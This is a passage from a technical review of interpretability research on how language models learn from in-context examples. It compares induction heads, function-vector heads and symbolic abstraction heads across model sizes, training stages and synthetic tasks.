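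Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads may be stronger when the head dimension (the length of each head's query, key and value vectors) is large relative to the size of the model. They also found that each model's function vectors restored its accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels, except in Pythia 2.8B.

| Model | Heads | Head dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 64 | Very low FV scores |
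| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | Unusually high maximum FV score |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | Unusually high maximum FV score |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 64 | Function vectors work |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | Function vectors fail to restore accuracy |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | Function vectors work |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | Very low FV scores, but function vectors work |

Head dimension can't fully explain the results, though it fits those for Pythia 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B. Function vectors worked in GPT-2 XL, although its heads are smaller than those of Pythia 2.8B. Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B have the same number of heads and the same head dimension, but Llama 2 7B has much lower FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that other differences in architecture may be responsible.

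FV heads can also have a large effect as a group even when each one scores low. If a larger model spreads the same function across more heads, each may restore little of the correct answer's probability, but removing all of them could still reduce accuracy a lot. The score also depends on how well the model performs with shuffled labels, because a model that still gets many answers right has less probability to regain. Raw FV scores are therefore a poor way to compare how much different models rely on their FV heads.

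### Earlier evidence for induction heads

Two earlier studies of large models credited induction heads with an important role in few-shot learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They estimated how sensitive the model's loss was to each head on 14 tasks, then removed heads from least to most important. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads.

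Bansal and colleagues also removed heads, starting with the least important, and added up the prefix-matching scores of those that remained. Most of the total was left after they removed 20% of heads, and it began to fall steeply only after they had removed about 40%. The heads that matter for these tasks therefore tend to have higher prefix-matching scores. But they did not ablate the induction heads as a group, so their evidence shows only that induction heads overlap with the heads that matter for these tasks. FV heads also tend to have high prefix-matching scores, so this overlap would exist even if few-shot accuracy depended mostly on FV heads.

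Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova present stronger evidence in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They mean-ablated the top 1% and top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers. In one kind of task, the models had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as repetition (X H X H), and "Bar" if they didn't. In another, the labels depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

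| Task and number of examples | Llama-3-8B: intact / induction / random | InternLM2-20B: intact / induction / random |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, ten | 91.3 / 59.7 / 85.9 | 88.1 / 73.4 / 86.9 |
| Recursion (V D D D), ten | 91.5 / 67.9 / 86.5 | 88.5 / 70.3 / 87.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, ten | 99.4 / 96.2 / 99.3 | 95.6 / 90.0 / 94.6 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 | 78.3 / 55.2 / 76.5 | 77.3 / 67.9 / 76.8 |

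The table gives accuracy in percent after removing 1% of the heads. In every case, accuracy was lower after removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores than after removing random heads. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the high-scoring heads also reduced the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention. On the letter tasks, for example, a label, line break or colon could no longer attend to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind, so the colon before the answer could not attend to the examples' labels. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell about as much as it had when they removed the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually fell more. They took this as evidence that the heads work by matching and copying. But in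 GPT-J, FV heads also attend mainly to the examples' outputs, so blocking attention to the labels would disable an FV head too.

Neither of their experiments controlled for FV scores. According to Yin and Steinhardt, the damage may have come from heads that act as both induction and FV heads. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on these two models or on tasks with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. The correct label in such a task usually appears in the prompt, so copying can help. Gao and Gao's circuit for invented labels also depends on heads that find matching labels and copy them. Repeating the Foo/Bar experiments with FV heads protected would show whether induction heads matter more for these tasks.

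### From induction heads to FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared eight snapshots from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then leveled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. These times are approximate because there were only eight snapshots.

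Many of the final FV heads had started out as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They offer two conjectures to explain this:

- **C1: Induction heads are an early version of FV heads.** A model first learns to copy, then builds on this to learn the more effective FV mechanism. This fits the order of events and the one-way change, but some FV heads never had high induction scores.
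- **C2: FV heads combine induction with another mechanism.** A head's induction score falls because it also takes on other work, and not because it stops doing induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without high induction scores still hurts accuracy.

The objection to C2 is weaker than it seems, because the exclusion removed only heads in the top 2% for induction. The remaining FV heads could still rely partly on induction.

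Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about step 1,000, well before FV heads had high scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the first gains and FV heads the later ones. But the timing alone doesn't show that induction heads are responsible.

A falling induction score doesn't always mean that a head is turning into an FV head. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In each model, Xu compared the first set of heads to pass a test for induction with the set that passed it at the end of training. The two sets shared only about a third of their combined heads. In OLMo, this was because new heads joined, but in the other two models, some strong early heads also stopped showing the induction pattern.

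Some of these heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text. In Pythia 1B, removing three of them lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points when induction heads first formed, but did not lower it by the end of training. In OLMoE, some former induction heads instead began attending to the previous copy of the current token. One of them no longer showed any induction pattern, but removing it still lowered copying accuracy by 3.1 points.

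Xu did not measure FV scores, so this study can't show how often induction heads become FV heads. The evidence for that change comes from other work, in which the same heads' FV scores rose as their induction scores fell. Xu's results also show that a head can contribute to copying without a high prefix-matching score, so removing the highest-scoring heads may leave part of a model's induction mechanism in place.

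C1 also raises the question of whether models need induction heads before they can form FV heads. Şahin and colleagues' training experiment addresses this directly, because their altered model had far fewer strong induction heads than the ordinary one. They tested both models on 34 tasks that don't require copying, with five examples per prompt. The answer to the query sometimes appeared in the examples by chance, so they also ran a version in which it never did.

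| Prompts | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Query's answer never in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The altered model did about as well as the unaltered one on standard prompts and better on prompts where copying the answer was impossible. On those prompts, the two models began to improve at about the same time. The FV heads that formed in the altered model were also important for its accuracy. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

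These results count against a strong version of C1, in which a model can't develop FV heads until it has many strong induction heads. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which some heads switch roles during ordinary training. As with concept heads, the experiment doesn't rule out some dependence on weak prefix matching.

The ordinary model did have a large advantage on three tasks with whole sentences as input, scoring 39.2% on standard prompts compared with 9.4% for the altered model. But its score fell to 4.7% when the query's answer never appeared in the examples. Copying can therefore matter a great deal when the prompt already contains the right label, as it did in many of Crosbie and Shutova's tests.

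### Models that reuse layers

The balance between the two kinds of head may also depend on how a model is built. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model had 36 separate layers and about 3 billion parameters. The "grown" model started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly copied a block of four middle layers until it had 36. After each copy, the new layers trained independently. The "looped" model applied one block of eight layers twice with the same weights, so it had only 28 separate layers.

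Copying layers also copied their induction heads. The 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model came from only four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first copy. The 12 strongest FV heads came from eight original heads. They developed later than the induction heads, which is the same order that Yin and Steinhardt found in Pythia.

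Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion, scoring the heads on 29 tasks and testing on 19 others. FV heads mattered more for few-shot performance than induction heads in all three models, but removing larger fractions of the induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard model. A model's size alone therefore doesn't determine how much its induction heads matter.

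They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the loss at each position in ordinary texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing FV heads mostly leveled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually raised the loss more. In the standard model, removing FV heads raised the loss more throughout the text, even though removing induction heads did more damage to token-loss difference. Both can be true because token-loss difference compares early and late positions, so equal damage at both leaves it unchanged.

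The greater reliance on induction heads could mean that the grown model uses each one more or that it has more strong ones. Its strongest heads had higher prefix-matching scores at the end of training than the standard model's, so removing the same fraction of heads took away more induction. The looped model's scores were close to the standard model's, so having more strong heads is a weaker explanation for its reliance. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

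The grown and looped models also made better use of examples than the standard model in some tests. With eight examples of school math problems, the grown model's accuracy was about seven percentage points above the standard model's, while the looped model's advantage had almost disappeared. In a separate experiment, much smaller models had to name handwritten characters, either by matching them to examples in the same sequence or by recalling their labels from training. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to learn from the examples than a standard 12-layer model did, but they were worse at recalling labels.

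It's unclear whether induction heads caused these gains, because copying or reusing layers changes every component in them, including the MLPs and FV heads, and Kapl and colleagues ablated heads only after training. To test this, researchers could grow a model while suppressing token copying, as Şahin and colleagues did, and see whether its advantage remains.

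## The smallest pretrained models in which these heads have been found

Token induction heads form in models with only two layers. Researchers have looked for most of the other mechanisms in larger models, usually with at least 2 billion parameters. A smaller model that learns poorly from examples might lack the relevant heads or have weaker versions of them.

### What "absent" and "weaker" predict

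If a small model lacks these heads, removing the best candidates should lower accuracy no more than removing random heads, and strengthening the candidates' outputs shouldn't help. In a family of models, the mechanism should then appear fairly suddenly at some size. If the small model has the heads but they are weaker than in larger models, removing them as a group should still lower accuracy more than removing random heads, and strengthening their outputs should raise it. Their effect should then grow gradually with model size.

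Low accuracy fits both explanations, since Wessel's patches showed that the circuit for ABA patterns can work before accuracy is high.

Counting the heads that pass a test can also make a mechanism look absent when it is spread over many heads with weak effects. Suppose a test counts only heads that shift the logits by at least 0.05. A model with one head at 0.08 passes, while a model with 20 heads at 0.04 each fails, even though those 20 heads might shift the logits by 0.8 together.

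The table gives the range of results for each mechanism. "Class-matching heads" are the later heads in Gao and Gao's circuit, which find the labels whose recorded class matches the query's.

| Mechanism | Smallest model with a positive result | Largest model with a negative result | Outside the tested range | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Two-layer models (Olsson and colleagues) | One-layer models | Above 70B | Prefix matching |
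| Class-matching heads | Qwen3 0.6B (Gao and Gao) | OLMo-2 1B | Below 0.6B, above 8B | Ablating single heads; in OLMo-2, tracking class matching during training |
| Function vectors | Pythia 70M (Yin and Steinhardt) | Pythia 2.8B | Below 70M, above 72B | Adding the vector to prompts with shuffled labels |
| Task vectors | Pythia 2.8B (Hendel and colleagues) | None | Below 2.8B, above 70B | Overwriting the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt |
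| Concept induction heads | A 1B model trained by Şahin and colleagues; Pythia 6.9B among public models | None | Below 1B, above 8B | Concept-copying score, plus ablation at 6.9B and above |
| Symbol abstraction heads | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Recent models below 2B, any above 72B | Patching with ten-example ABA and ABB prompts |
| Symbolic induction and retrieval heads | GPT-2 Small (124M) | None | Below 124M, above 72B | Patching with ten-example ABA and ABB prompts |

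Researchers have found class-matching heads and function vectors in smaller models than some where they looked for the same mechanism and didn't find it, so size alone can't determine whether a model has these mechanisms. For mechanisms with no negative results, the smallest model with a positive result is the smallest one researchers tested.

### Thirteen models on ABA and ABB patterns

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes the broadest comparison, covering 13 open models from four families. The researchers first measured accuracy with one to ten examples, using 500 prompts for each rule. They then patched every head in each model, using ten-example prompts and the same three tests they had used on Llama 3.1 70B.

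To set the significance threshold, they simulated what would happen if patching had no effect. For each pair of prompts, they randomly kept or swapped the measurements from before and after patching, and repeated this 5,000 times. As before, they allowed less than a 5% chance that any head in the model would pass by luck.

With ten examples, all nine models outside the GPT-2 family completed the patterns almost perfectly. All nine also had significant heads of all three kinds, arranged in early, middle and late layers. The smallest of the nine was Gemma 2 2B. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and did not show robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

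The table shows approximately how far the strongest head of each kind shifted the logits. A dash means that no head was significant.

| Model | Heads in model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 144 | – | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium (335M) | 384 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | – | 4.8 | 2.4 |
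| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 672 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,472 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,560 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

GPT-2's deficit is mostly in the first stage, the abstraction heads. When the researchers analyzed the two rules separately, they found very few significant abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB in any GPT-2 model. But all four models had symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads with substantial effects. Patching the symbolic induction heads pushed GPT-2 towards the answer the other rule would give, so some information about the rule must reach the end of the prompt. Many abstraction heads might each carry too little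 of this information to pass the significance threshold, or it might travel through other components.

Like FV scores, the scores of single heads are a poor measure of how well a model performs a task. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the strongest heads had smaller effects in the larger models, although all of these models performed the task almost perfectly. The larger models may spread the same computation across more heads. For the same reason, the test could have missed weak abstraction heads in GPT-2 XL, which has almost six times as many heads as Gemma 2 2B. The number of heads is less likely to be the whole explanation, however, because the test still found abstraction heads in two models with 5,120 heads.

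### Why the comparison doesn't set a size threshold

GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2 2B differ much more in their training than in their size, so comparing them doesn't establish that symbol abstraction heads appear somewhere between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters including its token vectors, less than twice as many as GPT-2 XL.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. Google trained Gemma 2 2B, released in 2024, on about 2 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many. Google also trained it to imitate the predictions of a larger model, which gives a small model more information per token. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the two models has robust abstraction heads. The researchers suggest that the mechanisms may emerge only at certain scales of model size or training data.

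The results within the GPT-2 family favor training data as the explanation. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but both were trained on the same text and neither had a significant abstraction head in the main analysis. If the heads simply grew stronger with size, they should have become easier to detect in the larger GPT-2 models. A sharp threshold just above 1.5 billion parameters would also fit these results, but it is less plausible because Li and Webb found abstraction heads in a network with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small after training it only on varied abstract patterns.

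A better test would compare models of different sizes trained on the same text. The Pythia models would be suitable, as would the Qwen2.5 models below 7 billion parameters, which the 13-model comparison did not include. Finding abstraction heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B would eliminate the apparent threshold, while finding them only in the larger versions would make size a much stronger explanation.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) covers this range, although it tests token induction heads. The researchers gave models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters synthetic token sequences to predict, then set the outputs of all their induction heads to zero. The two smaller models' performance fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect in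 any of the models.

The largest model may have had a second mechanism that the smaller ones lacked, or it may have had more weak induction heads that the selection missed. The experiment doesn't identify what remained after the ablation, so it can't show that the largest model was using function vectors or symbolic heads.

### Function and task vectors in models up to 3 billion parameters

Function vectors have more results in small models than any other abstract mechanism. The results extend down to Pythia 70M, where the FV heads have very low scores but their summed output still helps on prompts with shuffled labels, an easier test than zero-shot prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the capitals vector that Adler and colleagues added to zero-shot prompts conveyed only what kind of answer was needed. That vector came from heads chosen by a different method, so the two results aren't directly comparable,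 but they suggest that a small model can represent the kind of answer a task needs without being able to find the answer.

The failure in Pythia 2.8B probably doesn't mean that the model doesn't represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt could not restore its accuracy with the summed output of selected heads, but Hendel and colleagues transplanted its whole hidden state successfully. The task information may be spread over more heads than Yin and Steinhardt's method selects, or it may be in other components. But the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't settle the question.

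The evidence is much more consistent for models with at least 2 billion parameters. Several studies, including those by Adler and colleagues and by Wessel, have found working function vectors in Gemma 2 2B. Laiyk and colleagues found translation vectors in that model and in two others with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They chose small models to limit the cost of their experiments, so their results don't show whether larger models have stronger translation vectors. Todd and colleagues found largely consistent results across all sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

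Wang provides the closest comparison of effects by size among models below 2 billion parameters. The Pythia models in that study were trained on the same text and tested on the same tasks. The table shows how much, in nats, each model's preference for the correct label changed after Wang zeroed the writers (heads that support the correct answer) or the cancellers (heads that oppose it).

| Heads removed and rule | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
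|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, comparison | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.32 |
| Writers, divisibility | −0.39 | −0.99 | −0.49 |
| Cancellers, comparison | +0.29 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Cancellers, divisibility | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.13 |

The writers have the largest effect in Pythia 1B, on both kinds of rule, so their effect does not grow steadily with model size. This matches the unusually high FV scores that Yin and Steinhardt found in that model. Pythia 1B has few, large heads, and writers make up 6–7% of them, compared with 2–3% in the other two models, so removing the writers removes a larger share of the model. For models this close in size, the number and size of the heads may matter more than the number of parameters.

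Wang's results show that task-sensitive heads exist in a model with 410 million parameters. But these are not standard FV heads, and testing FV heads directly on the same prompts would provide stronger evidence.

Work on steering vectors gives some support to gradual growth. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream changes a model's behavior, but the vector need not come from examples or selected heads. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 sets of related concepts in Pythia models. The number that counted as steerable rose from five at 160 million parameters to nine at 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering on the target's probability grew by a factor of about 3.4. Both measures leveled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A set counted as steerable if it passed a threshold on a linear measure that correlates with the effect of steering, so the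 count is only indirect evidence of what the vectors can do.

The smallest model size at which task vectors appear is unknown. Hendel and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 2.8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues compared extracted and learned vectors in eight models, the smallest of which was Llama 3.2 3B.

### Concept induction heads below 7 billion parameters

Feucht and colleagues studied four models with 6.9 to 8 billion parameters. Şahin and colleagues later found concept heads in 1-billion-parameter models they trained.

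A small model could have heads that favor the rest of a word without depending on them as much as larger models do. Single concept heads have very small scores, so the main evidence that models rely on these heads comes from disabling many of them in the larger models. A useful test would be to disable equal shares of concept heads and random heads in models of several sizes, then compare the damage to translation.

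### Class-matching heads at four sizes

Gao and Gao provide the best evidence that these mechanisms can be present but weaker in small models. They studied base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts with 12 labeled sentences. The labels were invented words, rare words, correct class names or swapped class names. In each model, they disabled each head in the later layers in turn and counted those whose removal clearly reduced the model's preference for the correct label.

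| Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the correct invented label (nats) | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Heads that support the correct label | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Sum of their separate effects (nats) | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Largest single effect, as a share of the preference | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |

The supporting heads were present at every size, and their total effect nearly tripled from the smallest model to the largest, as the "weaker" explanation predicts. The two smaller models, which both have 28 layers, shared nine of these heads at the same layer and position. The two larger models, which both have 36 layers, shared their five strongest. Gao and Gao could not tell whether this overlap came from the task or from how the developers set up and trained the models.

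The growth is less clear relative to the models' overall preference for the correct label. Averaged over the four kinds of label, that preference rose from about 0.8 to 3.0 nats, a larger increase than in the heads' total effect. In proportion to this preference, the smallest model therefore depends on these heads at least as much as the largest does. The totals are also only rough measures, because they add up the effects of separate ablations.

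Another part of the circuit did not grow with model size. An early signal indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. When no label has repeated, the class-matching heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Gao and Gao added this signal, at each model's normal strength, to prompts in which every label was different. The preference for the correct label rose by 1.75 nats in the smallest model and by 0.95, 0.25 and 1.11 nats in the others. Only the increase at 4 billion parameters was too small to distinguish from zero.

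The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model is the clearest case of a missing mechanism. OLMo-2 models first learn to copy a repeated label, then to attend to the start of the prompt when no label repeats, and finally to match classes, but the 1-billion-parameter model never reaches the last stage and never learns the task. The 7-billion-parameter model does both. Since each was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, size seems to matter within this family.

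But Qwen3 0.6B is smaller than OLMo-2 1B and has the class-matching heads. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as many as OLMo-2 1B. The two families also differ in architecture and in the kind of training text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason. The size at which these heads appear seems to depend on how the model was trained.

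## Abstract mechanisms in small models trained on synthetic tasks

Pretrained GPT-2 models show no robust symbol abstraction heads, but they differ from newer models in size, training text and architecture. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time by training small networks from scratch. In November 2026, Li and Webb did this with ABA and ABB patterns. Their main models use GPT-2 Small's settings, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They have fewer parameters than GPT-2 Small (86 to 94 million) because their vocabularies are smaller.

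### What the trained models do

Each prompt consists of one complete three-token example and the first two tokens of the next. After "p q p r s" the answer is "r", and after "p q q r s" it is "s". The tokens are chosen anew for every prompt, so the rule can't be inferred from which tokens appear.

To find the heads that detect the rule, Li and Webb patched activations between examples such as "p q q" and "q p q", which follow different rules but end in the same token. Most of the effect came from three first-layer heads at the third token. These heads' attention patterns and outputs match those of the symbol abstraction heads in large models.

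Li and Webb found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the models seem to apply the rule by rotating the residual stream at the final position. In early layers, this vector holds the two query tokens in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B. Later layers rotate the subspaces for one rule but not the other, which moves the correct token to where the model reads its answer. Suppose each token is a single number and the model reads its answer from the second entry. For ABB, the vector (r, s) can stay as it is. For ABA, a quarter turn moves r into the second entry:

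$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r\\s\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-s\\r\end{pmatrix}$$

Linear classifiers support this account. At each layer, Li and Webb trained a classifier on one rule to predict whether the first query token was the answer, then tested it on the other rule. A classifier that detects roles will always be wrong on this test, because the answer has role A under one rule and role B under the other. The classifiers' predictions matched the token's role perfectly up to layer 4 and the correct answer perfectly from layer 7 (counting from 0). The change occurs between these layers, as expected if the rotation is gradual. But this test only reads the hidden states and doesn't intervene on the rotation.

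### Swapping roles and measuring the flip rate

Li and Webb did intervene on the representation of the rule. Write $z_{t,\ell}$ for the residual stream at token t after layer ℓ, and $t^*$ for the third token of the example. The role vectors are averages over 1,000 prompts for each rule:

$$\hat e_{A,\ell} = \mathbb E_{ABA}[z_{t^*,\ell}], \qquad \hat e_{B,\ell} = \mathbb E_{ABB}[z_{t^*,\ell}]$$

The two sets of prompts use the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects only the rule. In a new ABA prompt, the experimenter swaps the role at every layer:

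$$z_{t^*,\ell} \leftarrow z_{t^*,\ell} - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

For an ABB prompt, the signs are reversed. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt i after the swap, and $y_i^{\mathrm{opp}}$ is the correct answer under the opposite rule, the flip rate over N prompts is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i = y_i^{\mathrm{opp}}\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the model's answer switches to the opposite rule's answer on 380 of 400 prompts, the flip rate is 95%.

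A high flip rate shows that the model uses a representation of the rule that works for new combinations of tokens. It does not show which heads produce the representation or how later layers apply it. The swap may also be stronger than a natural change of rule, because the changes made at each layer add up in the residual stream.

### The effect of data diversity

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy.

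| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | Two: 5% | Ten: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The first row is the least surprising, because models trained on very few examples memorized them and failed on new prompts, so they had not learned the rule in any form. In the other rows, the models could solve new prompts even when the flip rate was low. The comparison between two and ten rules also changes pattern length, since the ten rules are five-token patterns such as ABCBA. The extra length may account for some of the difference.

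The last row reports a test of whether models relied on a shortcut. During training, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, which Li and Webb call role-token bias. When every token was tied to a role, a model could solve the task by memorizing these associations, so Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. Models trained on fully biased data with a vocabulary of 100 failed the reversed prompts, but models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias, perhaps because the rule is easier to learn than thousands of associations.

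Low diversity can delay the mechanism without preventing it. In models with vocabularies of 50 and 100, the flip rate rose sharply when training continued well after accuracy had leveled off. This resembles grokking, in which a network switches to a more general solution long after it has fitted its training data. The vocabulary results in the table therefore show only how early the mechanism forms.

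A much smaller model learned an abstract representation of the rule without this delay. Using a vocabulary of 50, Li and Webb compared the 12-layer model with a two-layer model that has only 0.53 million parameters. The two-layer model took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. The 12-layer model's flip rate was 0% when it solved the task and rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

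Li and Webb found a similar effect of diversity on a task that requires binding. For example, the answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". When they swapped the binding IDs that link each name to its attribute, the flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies. It fell from 100% to 44% as role-token bias increased to its maximum.

### Networks without standard attention

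Transformers have several features that might help them represent roles. Li and Webb removed three of these one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. One variant had separate MLP weights for every position, and another used the same vector for a token's query, key and value. Both reached a flip rate of 100%, like the standard model. The third variant computed attention scores with a small neural network instead of a dot product, and its flip rate averaged about 90%.

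Li and Webb also trained an MLP without attention, which received the whole prompt as a single vector. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. They conclude that symbolic mechanisms are caused mainly by data diversity, not architecture. How the MLP implements the rule is unknown, since it has no attention heads to examine.

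This conclusion needs a further qualification because the test prompts contained new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied symbols that never appear in training. In one of their tasks, a network must output +1 if two symbols are the same and −1 if they differ. They proved that ordinary MLPs fail on unseen symbols in such tasks, regardless of the amount of training data.

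For a simplified transformer, they proved that the error on a new string x is at most

$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

with high probability. Here $\hat f(x)$ is the network's output, $f_*(z)$ is the correct label for the pattern z, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. A smaller δ makes the guarantee more certain but the bound looser. The data diversity ρ is large when no symbol fills the pattern's slots much more often than the others. More examples alone cannot make the bound arbitrarily small, because the second term depends only on diversity.

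The result covers tasks whose answer is a number. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that when the answer is an unseen symbol, as it would be for ABA and ABB, transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy it unless the architecture is modified. A network can therefore represent a rule abstractly for all the tokens it knows and still be unable to apply it to a new one.

### A construction by hand

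Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, wrote the mechanism themselves to show what a transformer can compute. Their task is to infer a template from one example, such as turning "x was V by y" into "V(y, x)", and apply it to new phrases, which can be strings of meaningless symbols.

They wrote the solution as a list of condition–action rules in their own programming language and built compilers that translate these programs into transformer weights. Each layer carries out one rule. Matching queries with keys tests the condition, and the values carry out the action. The residual stream at each position stores variables, such as the symbol itself and the part of the template it belongs to. To start the next phrase of an answer, the network first finds which part comes next in the example's answer, then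 fetches the contents of that part from the new question. These two steps correspond closely to symbolic induction and retrieval.

The language can express any computable function, although the compiled networks use a modified attention that selects a single position instead of averaging over many. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

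Smolensky and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained small networks on the template task. A small GPT-style model got 99.97% of new prompts right when the symbols were familiar, but only 0.7% when the symbols had appeared in training only in prompts where the task was to repeat a single symbol. Accuracy dropped to 69% when each phrase had seven symbols instead of one, two or four, and to 22% when a template had seven phrases. The model had learned something general about templates but had tied it to particular symbols, much as Li and Webb's models did when the training data allowed it.

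### Longer patterns and changing meanings

Other small models have learned to complete patterns that were not in their training data. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) used 1,806 patterns of eight symbols, such as ABCABCAB, and kept 20% for testing. Each sequence shows four versions of one pattern in different digits, such as "12312312" and "45645645". They measured accuracy on the last digit of the fourth version.

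All five three-layer models reached about 98% or more. Of the five two-layer models, four reached 96% or more and one reached only 60%. None of the four one-layer models learned the task. Token induction heads also need at least two layers.

The successful models contained what Al-Saeedi and Härmä call an abstraction head. When the model has to continue "4564564", this head attends to the last digit of "12312312", which has the same position in its repeating pattern as the digit the model must predict. Despite its name, the head behaves more like a symbolic induction head than like the symbol abstraction heads in Li and Webb's models. It appeared only in the second or third layer.

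The evidence that this head carries the pattern is weak because it comes from attention maps, not ablation. All the versions have the same length, so the head could find the right place by attending a fixed number of tokens back. Some models succeeded at a variant of the task without such a head.

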